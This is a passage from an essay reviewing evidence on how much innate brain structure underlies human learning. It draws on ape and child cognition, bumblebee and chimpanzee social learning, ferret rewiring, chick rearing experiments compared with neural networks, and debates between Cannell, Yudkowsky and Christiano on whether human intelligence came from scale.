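The reverse mistake is to extend the human figure to our ancestors. On a logarithmic scale, the tripling of brain volume in hominins equals about 11 standard deviations of brain volume among people today. Multiplied by 0.24, that is 2.6 standard deviations of test score, or 40 IQ points. The difference between an australopith and a modern person seems much larger. But the human figure may be misleading here, because differences in brain volume among people partly reflect body size, and men have larger brains than women without a consistent difference in IQ. An IQ scale may also be meaningless for a species that could not take the test. If the estimate is even roughly right, the scaling view can be correct only if something magnified the effect of size, such as thresholds in memory or the accumulation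 of knowledge across generations.

### Toddlers and apes

The best-known evidence for a specific human addition comes from *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed the set of tests that Pika later adapted, and gave it to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools that would work. In the social tasks, participants had to follow a person's gaze, use a pointing gesture to find food, or copy a demonstrated solution.

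| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The gap was largest in social learning, where most children copied the solution and few apes did. Herrmann and colleagues argued that a general increase in ability did not explain the gap, because children with better memory and faster learning should have done better than apes on both kinds of task. A specific tendency to attend to and learn from other people would explain these results.

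There is good reason to be cautious about this argument, because the children were toddlers while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Nobody doubts that a ten-year-old human would beat a ten-year-old chimpanzee at the physical tasks, so the equal scores describe only one point in development. Pika and colleagues mention a study by Victoria Wobber and others that followed children, chimpanzees and bonobos over time and found that the children's skills developed faster. A general advantage could therefore have existed at two and a half but been too small to show.

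The physical tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect a difference between apes and toddlers. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to the apes'. Yet a macaque's brain is about a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's, and great apes clearly did better in Deaner's much broader comparison.

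Upbringing probably accounts for part of the social gap. The person who pointed or demonstrated was always human, and the children had spent their whole lives with humans who point and demonstrate. Jamie Russell and colleagues found that apes raised by people with a great deal of communication did better on the social tasks than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing (*The role of socio-communicative rearing environments*, 2011). Apes also have more social understanding than researchers once thought. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that direct information to group members who lack it, and that look in advance towards where a person wrongly believes an object is.

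Even so, the result is hard to explain by capacity alone. Copying a short demonstration doesn't obviously take more memory than tracking a reward under moving cups, which the apes did well. Children seem to have an early readiness to learn from others. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the psychologist Christian Kliesch's proposal that this readiness originates in the first year of life. Human infants are curious long before they can move about, so they spend months watching the people who look after them, whereas young chimpanzees can explore alone. If Kliesch is right, slower motor development could have produced a lasting readiness to learn from others without any new brain circuit for it.

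### How a small gain in copying could have large effects

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna argue that much of what looks like human intelligence is knowledge that earlier generations collected. No individual could invent a kayak, let alone an engine, from nothing. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people with inherited knowledge lived comfortably. Michael Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, because people copy each other's knowledge accurately enough to keep it and then improve on it.

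Henrich built a simple model of this process in *Demography and cultural evolution* (2004). In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but attempts vary and a few turn out better. The average change in skill per generation is

β × (ln N + 0.577) − α,

where α measures how much skill a typical attempt loses and β how much the attempts vary. Take 100 learners and set β to 1, so the first term is 5.18. If α is 5.5, the group loses 0.32 units of skill per generation, and difficult techniques disappear. If α is 5.0, the group gains 0.18 units per generation, and techniques keep improving. A 9 per cent reduction in the loss from copying is the difference between a species that keeps losing its inventions and one that builds on them.

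A group with the poorer copying ability can also pass the tipping point, with no biological change, if it has more than about 137 learners. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that such models rest on unrealistic assumptions and that the archaeological evidence for an effect of population size is weak. Henrich's model does assume that everyone can identify and copy the best person, and it puts no limit on how far a skill can improve. The general idea of a tipping point seems sound without those assumptions.

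Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues simulated the evolution of brain size in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their model, a larger brain can store more knowledge, and knowledge brings in the food that a larger brain needs. Brain size and knowledge can then drive each other upward, and accurate copying makes this runaway process more likely. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats this as one of two main explanations for the speed of human brain growth. The other is competition to outwit rivals, in which each gain in cunning favours more cunning in everyone else.

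In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. This offers some support for the idea that chances to learn from others favour better learning in general, though two species can differ for many other reasons. The Sumatran animals also explored more cautiously and less roughly, which may have been enough to explain their better results.

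Tomasello puts more weight on motivation, arguing that humans have a special readiness to share goals, plans and attention, which he calls shared intentionality. de Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, objects that Tomasello understates apes' social abilities. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* raises the problem that the present benefits of widespread cooperation do not explain why the disposition first evolved in our lineage and not in the chimpanzee's, because selection does not act on future benefits.

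The cultural account fits the inherited-structure view well, because a small change could draw on learning abilities that apes already had. It also fits the scaling view if better copying came from a larger memory. A disposition to share attention would be a new prior, though a small one compared with an innate grammar. The account mainly weakens a common argument that modern achievements show evolution added a large amount of new structure to the hominin brain. People 50,000 years ago had nearly the same biology but no mathematics or engines, so those achievements are a poor measure of what evolution added.

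### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learn what they cannot invent

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others something too difficult to discover alone. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this directly.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a puzzle box to 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to operate the box, and 14 others learned the skill.

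In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with two tabs. A bee had to push the first tab out of the way, which earned no reward, before it could push the second and reach sugar water. Untrained colonies never opened the box. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but several bees then learned both steps from these demonstrators without that extra reward.

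A bumblebee has at most about a million neurons, so this kind of learning requires neither a large brain nor anything specific to humans. But people designed both solutions and taught them to the first animals in each experiment. Neither experiment shows animals repeatedly improving a technique, which Henrich's model requires.

In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genes and tool use at 35 wild chimpanzee sites. Populations with recent genetic links were more likely to share complex sets of tools, possibly because migrating females carried the techniques with them. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in the same year that many animals accumulate some knowledge but then stop, and that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended. If so, hominins needed only to overcome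 whatever limits accumulation in other species, rather than evolve it from nothing. Better copying, larger groups, more memory and language could each have done that.

### What apes can learn of language

In the 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, at home, and after years of effort she could say about four words. Apes have poor control of their voices, so later researchers used gestures and symbols. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught the chimpanzee Washoe about 130 signs. Herbert Terrace's team then recorded thousands of sign combinations by the chimpanzee Nim and concluded in *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979) that these combinations were not sentences. Nim often copied what his teacher had just signed, and his longer combinations mostly repeated the same few signs.

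Wild apes combine calls more systematically than Nim's signs would suggest. In *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo communication system* (2025), Mélissa Berthet and colleagues recorded 700 bonobo calls and call combinations, noting over 300 features of the situation for each one. They found four combinations whose meaning depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, roughly as an adjective modifies a noun. The researchers inferred these meanings from context, and nobody has shown that bonobos put one such combination inside another, as merge would allow.

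Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025, remains the strongest case for language ability in an ape. He began to use symbols on a keyboard after watching his adoptive mother's lessons, without being taught himself. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (2026), Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi chose the cup that still held pretend juice about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. He also chose real juice over pretend juice in most trials, so he probably had not just mistaken the pretend juice for real juice. One unusual ape cannot show what is typical of the species, but the result suggests that imagining pretend objects, another supposedly human ability, has roots in apes.

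Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested the bonobo Kanzi on 660 spoken English requests in *Language comprehension in ape and child* (1993). He responded correctly to 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl called Alia. But many of the requests make sense from the words alone, since an ape that hears "ball" and "bowl" can guess that the ball goes into the bowl.

The linguist Robert Truswell therefore looked at requests that required grouping two nouns into one phrase, such as a request to fetch two named objects. Kanzi got only 22 per cent of these right and usually dealt with just one of the objects, while Alia got 68 per cent right. Yet Kanzi did well on requests to put one object in another, which also name two things. An account based on merge predicts this sort of difference, but a simple memory account does not. The result comes from fewer than 20 such requests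 to a single bonobo, so the test would be worth repeating with other language-trained apes while some are still alive.

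## Rearing and rewiring experiments on what brains start with

Fossils, DNA and comparisons with apes do not settle how much human learning relies on brain structure that evolved earlier. A child may learn to read within a year or two because the brain uses a very general learning method, as the scaling view implies, or because it inherits many priors. Researchers study what a brain starts with mainly by sending unusual input to part of it or by controlling everything a young animal sees.

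### One circuit repeated across the cortex

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of neurons that runs through all its layers. If he was right, visual and auditory cortex process signals in much the same way and do different jobs mainly because their inputs and outputs differ. The genome could then specify one learning circuit to be repeated across the cortex, and a larger cortex would be a more powerful general learner.

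Early cell counts supported him. In *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex* (1980), Rockel, Hiorns and Powell found about 110 neurons in a thin strip through the depth of the cortex, in several areas and in species from mice to humans. Only the primary visual cortex of primates differed, with more than twice as many. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues later found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortical surface varies about threefold among primate species.

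According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with much the same features throughout. Chemical signals and neural activity then make its areas different, so the differences come partly from the genome and partly from input.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

To test how much the input matters, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes would grow into the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons destroy a midbrain target of the fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the thalamus, which leaves the auditory relay without its usual input.

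When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of neurons responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as in normal visual cortex, and the connections between patches also looked more like those of visual cortex than auditory cortex. The surgeons had not touched the cortex, so the new input must have shaped its circuits.

The team then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound. The animals still recognised light as light after the team destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but they largely lost this ability when the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

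Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that even this famous result does not amount to a change in what the cortex does. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and thereby contributes to behaviour. The ferrets only had to detect a light, and nobody showed that they used the new map of angles to tell one line from another. The auditory cortex may also have been partly suited to visual input already, since *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* found some neurons there that respond to visual stimuli in ordinary ferrets.

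Sur's team had suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar, stereotyped operations on any input, which is close to Mountcastle's proposal. If all cortex performs the same operation, new input will never produce a new computation, so a lack of reorganisation in this strict sense is not evidence against a uniform cortex. But the ferret experiments do not show that all cortex is uniform either. Visual and auditory cortex receive signals from the thalamus in a similar way, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had been routed to prefrontal cortex.

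### When a sense is missing

Blindness and deafness change the input to the brain without surgery. The visual cortex of people born blind becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* reports that the response grows as the language becomes more complex. Visual cortex did not evolve for language, so if it helps blind people understand sentences, that would be good evidence that cortex can learn almost anything.

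The evidence that the visual cortex helps blind people read Braille is weak. In one experiment, researchers aimed magnetic pulses, which briefly disrupt the tissue beneath them, at the back of blind readers' heads, over the visual cortex. The readers made twice as many Braille errors as when the pulses went into the air. But as Makin and Krakauer point out, the pulses did more harm there than over the area that receives touch from the reading hand, which ought to matter at least as much. Pulses also affect connected regions, so disrupting the visual cortex may not have caused the errors.

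Brain scans leave similar doubts. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that spoken words activated early visual areas in people born blind but not in sighted people. However, this activity revealed little about fine differences in meaning, and it is unknown whether it affects understanding. Such responses may come from connections that everyone has. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* found that activity in the primary visual area followed the rhythm of intelligible speech, and suggests that existing links between hearing and vision become stronger.

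In blind people, areas further along the visual pathway mostly keep their usual functions. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Other areas respond to faces or scenes that blind people explore by hand. The layout of these areas must therefore depend a good deal on something other than sight, most likely inherited connections.

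Deaf cats show the same pattern. Cooling one of the higher auditory areas makes it hard for hearing cats to locate sounds and for deaf cats to locate things by sight, so in deaf cats the area still locates things, but using vision instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, and Makin and Krakauer conclude from this that primary areas are much less flexible.

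That conclusion may be too general. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets with severe early hearing loss. In the core auditory cortex, 72 per cent of the neurons responded to touch, compared with 1 per cent in hearing ferrets. The fibres reaching this cortex came from essentially the same places in both groups, so touch signals had probably entered the auditory pathway at an earlier stage. The experiment did not test whether the ferrets used these responses.

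The visual cortex can also support sight after years without it. Children as old as 12 see something as soon as surgeons remove the dense cataracts they were born with, and they fall for some of the same visual illusions as other people. Some may have seen a little light before surgery, but their recovery would be hard to explain if other senses had fully taken over their visual cortex. On balance, the cortex can accept many kinds of input, but its inherited connections strongly influence what each part does with them.

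### What newborn animals prefer

Newborn animals provide more direct evidence of old priors. Chicks are useful because they can walk within a day and need no parent, so researchers can control everything the chicks see. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat.

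Their preference for faces and heads is equally broad. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that inexperienced chicks approach the stuffed head of a hen, a duck or a polecat. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes an experiment in which two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled images with matching colours and detail. These priors direct a chick towards animals but don't specify what its mother looks like. The chick learns those details by imprinting, the rapid attachment of a young bird to something it sees early in life.

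Within hours of birth, human newborns follow a face-like pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled or inverted one. They have already seen some faces by then, and some psychologists think newborns prefer any pattern with more detail in the upper half. *Origins of Knowledge* cites experiments in which newborns followed face-like patterns more than other top-heavy ones, which suggests a more specific preference.

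Studies of monkeys conflict on whether a preference for faces is innate. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, but Michael Arcaro and colleagues, in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), raised macaques without letting them see faces and found that they looked more at hands than at faces. The macaques also lacked the patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces in other monkeys. Monkeys may be born with an early preference for faces but need experience to develop the cortical areas used to recognise them.

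A crude preference of this kind takes little information to specify. Choosing three spots on a ten-by-ten grid, two for eyes and one for a mouth, takes

log₂(161,700) ≈ 17 bits.

The genome must also link this template to circuits for seeing and moving, but it doesn't have to describe any particular face. If those circuits already existed, hundreds of such preferences could fit into a few kilobytes, so an animal could have many useful priors without much detailed knowledge.

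### Chicks and networks that see one object

Recognising an object from a new angle seems to need more than a simple preference, because the image on the retina can change completely. In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each alone in a white chamber. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, he showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time near their own object, even when it was shown from 11 ranges of viewpoints they had never seen. Wood concluded that newborn brains contain powerful machinery for recognising objects.

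In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a general learner could do the same. They used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units whose connections change with training.

1. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved around it while a camera on its head recorded up to 80,000 images.
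2. They trained networks on the images, without labels. Some networks learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, and others for images that came close together in time.
3. They stopped the training and added a simple classifier, which learned to tell the two objects apart from the network's output. The classifier trained on 11 ranges of views, and the researchers tested it on the twelfth.

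Most of the networks were convolutional, so each unit took input from only a small patch of the image and the same detectors applied everywhere. This design itself builds in an assumption about space. To measure how much the design contributed, the researchers also tested untrained networks with random connections. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
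|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Learning accounted for most of the above-chance performance in the smaller networks, but in the largest, the design alone accounted for 26 of the 30 percentage points above chance. This design repeats one simple rule, so a strong prior need not take much information to specify.

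The researchers then removed most of this prior by using transformers, networks that learn which parts of an image to combine and do not assume that neighbouring parts belong together. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had trained these networks to reduce the quantity

−log [ (e^(2s₁) + e^(2s₂)) / Σ e^(2s) ].

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the network's output for one image is to its outputs for the next two, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. The quantity falls when images within about 300 milliseconds of each other get similar outputs and images from other times get different ones. Successive images usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so the network learns to ignore these changes in angle.

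Transformers with at least three layers matched or outperformed the chicks, although convolutional networks scored about 7 points higher. In the 2024 study, most of the networks that learned from sequences of images over time also did well or poorly on the same views as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues therefore withdrew Wood's conclusion and argued that chicks need only a general system for learning from sequences. Other rearing experiments support the importance of experience. Chicks fail to recognise their object from new views if it moves too fast or jerkily while they are learning. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognise solid-looking objects but not line drawings of them.

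The comparison favours the networks in some ways, because the classifier had labelled examples of both objects, whereas each chick had seen only one object and had no labels. The networks still beat chance when the classifier was trained on a single range of views, and most succeeded in a further test without labels.

The amounts of training are also hard to compare. At ten images per second of waking life, a chick would see about 3 million images in its first week, far more than the networks' 80,000. But the transformers went through their images 100 times, for 8 million presentations, more than two and a half times the chick's total.

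The researchers also programmed the virtual chick to keep its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber, whereas real chicks have to find something worth watching for themselves, using inborn preferences and imprinting. The results with these networks show that object recognition may need few priors about objects, as long as something else directs the learner's attention. This fits the idea of a flexible cortex beside an older steering system.

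### Activity before the eyes open

Animals may start learning before they see anything. During development, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina and travel into the brain. Neighbouring cells fire together in these waves, so even without light the brain can learn which signals come from nearby points.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on 160,000 images of simulated waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines. Later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and their units responded to larger parts of the image. Newborn visual systems have a similar organisation. Untrained networks had none of these features, and neither did networks trained on the images in scrambled order.

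The experiment does not support Pandey and colleagues' conclusion that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. Genes help to build the retina that produces the waves, and the researchers chose the network's layers and learning rule. The shape result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the waves presumably contained no colour information for the network to learn from.

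More importantly, showing that activity can produce this organisation does not show that it does so in animals. Makin and Krakauer cite an experiment on fish in which working visual circuits formed without any neural activity during development. In mice with disrupted retinal waves, a rough map of the visual field still forms, though its connections are less precise. Genes probably lay out the rough map, and activity refines it. An animal that learns from its own retinal waves is also using inherited structure, because evolution shaped those waves.

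### Reading and arithmetic

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations of 25 years, and until recently most people could not read. Written arithmetic is similarly young. Human brains therefore cannot contain much structure that evolved for either skill, so both skills are good tests of what older brain structures can do.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen propose an explanation called neuronal recycling, in which a new cultural skill takes over part of an older brain system whose function is already close to what the skill needs. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* explains that recycling in this strict sense requires the older function to partly survive and to limit what people can easily learn. According to the rival account, a general learning system can acquire any skill with enough practice.

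Readers of very different scripts use much the same spot on the underside of the left temporal lobe. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that this area responds to faces in adults who cannot read, while in readers the response to faces is mostly on the right. In schoolchildren, responses to words appear in areas that earlier responded most to tools or limbs. The neural capacities that reading builds on are probably older than hominins, because in monkeys with no training in letters, a simple classifier can use the activity of neurons in the corresponding region to tell words from nonword letter strings.

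A general learner might also use this region, because it already handles detailed shapes. Recycling's more distinctive prediction is that old visual habits will interfere with learning to read. The visual system usually treats mirror images as the same object, but readers must tell *b* from *d*. Régine Kolinsky and Tânia Fernandes found in *A cultural side effect* that readers had more trouble than illiterate adults judging that mirror-image pictures showed the same familiar object, so learning to read had evidently changed an older skill.

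The shapes of letters may also have adapted to the brain. Mark Changizi and colleagues found in 2006 that the ways strokes meet in writing systems around the world resemble the ways edges meet in natural scenes. If letters did adapt to the brain, children learn to read quickly partly because people kept the scripts that were easy to learn.

The appearance of symbols does not fully explain where the brain processes them. The letter O and the digit 0 look almost identical, but *A number-form area in the blind* describes separate areas for letters and number symbols, in consistent places even in people who have never seen either. It suggests that the letter area has strong links to language and the number area to an older system for judging quantity. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) found that brain connections in five-year-olds who could not yet read predicted where their reading area would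 appear three years later. However, *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* cautions that activity in the reading area of blind people may reflect language in general rather than letters.

Arithmetic seems to draw on circuits for space as well as quantity. People tend to overestimate the results of addition and underestimate those of subtraction. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* links these errors to a part of the parietal lobe that also keeps track of space during eye movements. The computer model in *Spatial Intuition in Elementary Arithmetic* (Chen and Verguts, 2012) performs arithmetic with the kind of transformation the parietal lobe uses for space. This shows that such reuse is possible, but it doesn't show that people calculate this way.

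*The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* gives culture a larger role, because numerical ability varies greatly between societies and an inherited sense of quantity cannot produce exact arithmetic by itself. Even that sense may need little innate structure, since neural networks trained for other visual tasks can develop a sense of number.

Part of Dehaene's account is hard to test. When a referee asked for a cultural invention that did not depend on recycling, *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* replied that every invention depends on it, because each has to use cortex that already had another function. That makes recycling true almost by definition. The testable claim is that old circuits make some skills and scripts easier to learn than others, and the mirror-image errors support it. But these circuits may themselves be partly products of experience, as the macaques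 raised without faces suggest. People learning to read may therefore be recycling something they learned in infancy rather than a prior that evolved long before hominins.

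## Arguments and experiments from machine learning

Machine learning offers another way to study how much a learner needs to start with. Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data, can enlarge an artificial neural network and measure how much it improves. Some of them think hominin evolution enlarged a primate brain in much the same way.

### The argument from a short period

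The argument runs like this:

1. Six to seven million years ago, our ancestors could learn about as much as chimpanzees can now.
2. Humans can learn far more.
3. The time since then was too short for selection to add much innate structure.
4. In that time, the brain roughly tripled in size and childhood became longer.
5. So most of the gain came from a larger brain that trained for longer.
6. So a general learner needs little innate structure, and general intelligence is mostly a matter of scale.

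Calculations of how fast selection can add information support premise 3 fairly well, at least as a case against large mechanisms whose parts work only together. They do not establish 5, because a small amount of new structure can have large effects. The inference from 5 to 6 is weaker still, because it draws a conclusion about what any learner needs from a claim about what hominins added.

### Cannell's case for scale

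Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, quantifies this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He compares brains by training compute, the total number of operations a learner performs while it learns. He estimates that humans use about ten times as much as other primates. He attributes a factor of three to a larger brain, another factor of three to a longer childhood, and the rest to small adjustments to the brain's design.

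His estimate for the human total is simple. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he assumes that synapses perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second and that a person trains for about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations.

A brain with a third of the synapses that learned for a third as long would perform a ninth as many operations. If the total difference is a factor of ten, the adjustments have to account for only a factor of 10/9, or about 1.1. But in a comment on the same post, Cannell puts the effect of a longer childhood at perhaps a factor of two, which leaves about 1.7 for the adjustments. His figures are too rough to show that the adjustments hardly mattered.

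Cannell thinks this increase was enough for language to appear, and that the remaining gains came from language, which let people pass on what they had learned. He thinks this transition can happen only once.

He had set out the theory behind this in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). In this theory, a brain starts with a general learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else. Cannell contrasts it with evolved modularity, the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind consists of many inborn programs for particular problems.

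His argument from the genome gives a reason why enlarging a brain could be easy. The genome can specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons, but in a much larger brain it can specify only modules and how to connect them. Each module grows by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but building it need not take more instructions than building a small region.

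Cannell also expects the innate part of the brain to contain very little information compared with what the brain learns. This is almost certainly true, but it would be on all three views. He estimates the brain's storage capacity at about 10 terabytes, some 13,000 times the 750 megabytes of the whole genome. A small prior can still greatly reduce how much the brain has to learn, as the 17-bit template for a face suggests.

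A reader commenting on *The brain as a universal learning machine* objected that specialised regions lie in much the same places in different people, and that some newborn mammals already behave in complex ways. A shared layout could come from shared inputs and a rough initial plan, which Cannell's theory allows. The behaviour of newborns is harder for his theory to explain, unless the older parts of the brain produce nearly all of it.

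Quintin Pope, who writes about machine learning, takes a similar view in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He thinks the main architectural difference between human and other primate brains is probably scale, rather than the relative sizes of regions or the pace of maturation. The anatomy only partly supports this, because the arcuate fasciculus seems to have changed more than would be expected from the growth of the cortex.

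### Yudkowsky's case for better algorithms

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to improvements in hominins' cognitive algorithms, the methods of thinking built into the brain. He argues that if evolution could have made a human by enlarging an *Australopithecus* fourfold, the path from *Australopithecus* to humans would have been much shorter.

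This argument depends on brains having grown about as fast as they could. Very weak average selection for larger brains would have been enough to produce the growth that occurred. Energy needs and difficult births could have slowed growth for millions of years even if greater size was the only change needed.

Yudkowsky's argument from energy is more interesting. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made each additional neuron more valuable.

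Better algorithms could have had this effect, but so could having more to learn from others or facing cleverer rivals. A richer diet could also have made it easier to fuel a large brain. The brain's growth is good evidence that the balance of benefits and drawbacks changed, but much weaker evidence of why it changed.

He also points out that size and algorithms can make each other more valuable. A clever new algorithm would be of little use in a brain the size of a spider's, so selection would hardly favour it. If ability were size multiplied by efficiency, and hominins tripled the size and doubled the efficiency, ability would rise sixfold. Removing the better algorithm would then halve ability, and removing the extra size would cut it to a third. The question of what percentage of human ability comes from scale may therefore have no single answer.

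In *Debating Yudkowsky*, the economist Robin Hanson lists other evidence for an architectural difference, including that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists and that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson replies that the link between test scores could arise from people's choice of partners or from some general feature of brain chemistry. The scores are also poor evidence because they describe differences among people, who presumably all share whatever architecture separates humans from chimpanzees.

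### What earlier evolution selected for

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees can show anything. He was answering the argument that the rapid rise of humans makes a similar jump in AI likely. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also examines this argument. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano starts from the premise that evolution selects for fitness, and intelligence increases only when it happens to help.

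Chimpanzees are bad at engineering partly because their ancestors were never selected for anything like it. A trait that has not been under selection can change very quickly once selection starts to act on it. Farmers bred cabbage, broccoli and cauliflower from one wild species within a few thousand years, although the plant had produced nothing like a cauliflower in the millions of years before. Few people would conclude from the vegetables' very different appearances that each needed a new kind of plant biology.

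Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still informative. Selection prepared our ancestors for problems such as making stone tools and outwitting each other, but the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. He argues that a modest change to an ape's brain must therefore have made it useful for a very wide range of problems. Christiano can accept this, since his point is that large changes in outcomes don't require large changes in design. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* adds that there must be simple changes that would help chimpanzees accumulate culture, because that is probably how humans evolved.

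Christiano's reply makes human achievements weaker evidence for large amounts of new brain structure. But it doesn't favor scale, because the simple change could have been either a bigger brain or a stronger tendency to copy others.

### Little added and little needed

Artificial networks show why a small addition is a poor guide to what a skill requires. A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. In *LoRA* (2021), Edward Hu and colleagues adapted it to new tasks by training only about 17 million numbers, about a ten-thousandth as many as full retraining would.

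Adjusting 17 million numbers in this last step is enough to make the network answer questions about a database in plain English only because the network was already trained. The same adjustment to an untrained network would achieve almost nothing. Similarly, if the brains of early hominins already contained priors that took a long time to evolve, the step from 5 to 6 is mistaken because it leaves out those priors. Under Worden's limits, the brain design that hominins inherited could be 1,000 times as large as what they added.

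Cannell writes that neural circuits varied and underwent selection on a vast scale for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks several distant lineages evolved similar solutions, which suggests that good general learners are not very hard to evolve. Crows and apes are both clever, which is some evidence for this. But birds and mammals inherited their basic brain plan from the same early vertebrates, so their later similarities do not show how hard that plan was to evolve.

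### Priors in the genome

Zador's 2019 paper, which supplied the earlier examples of inborn behaviour, also explains what form priors could take. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. To name one neuron among 10¹¹ as the target of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

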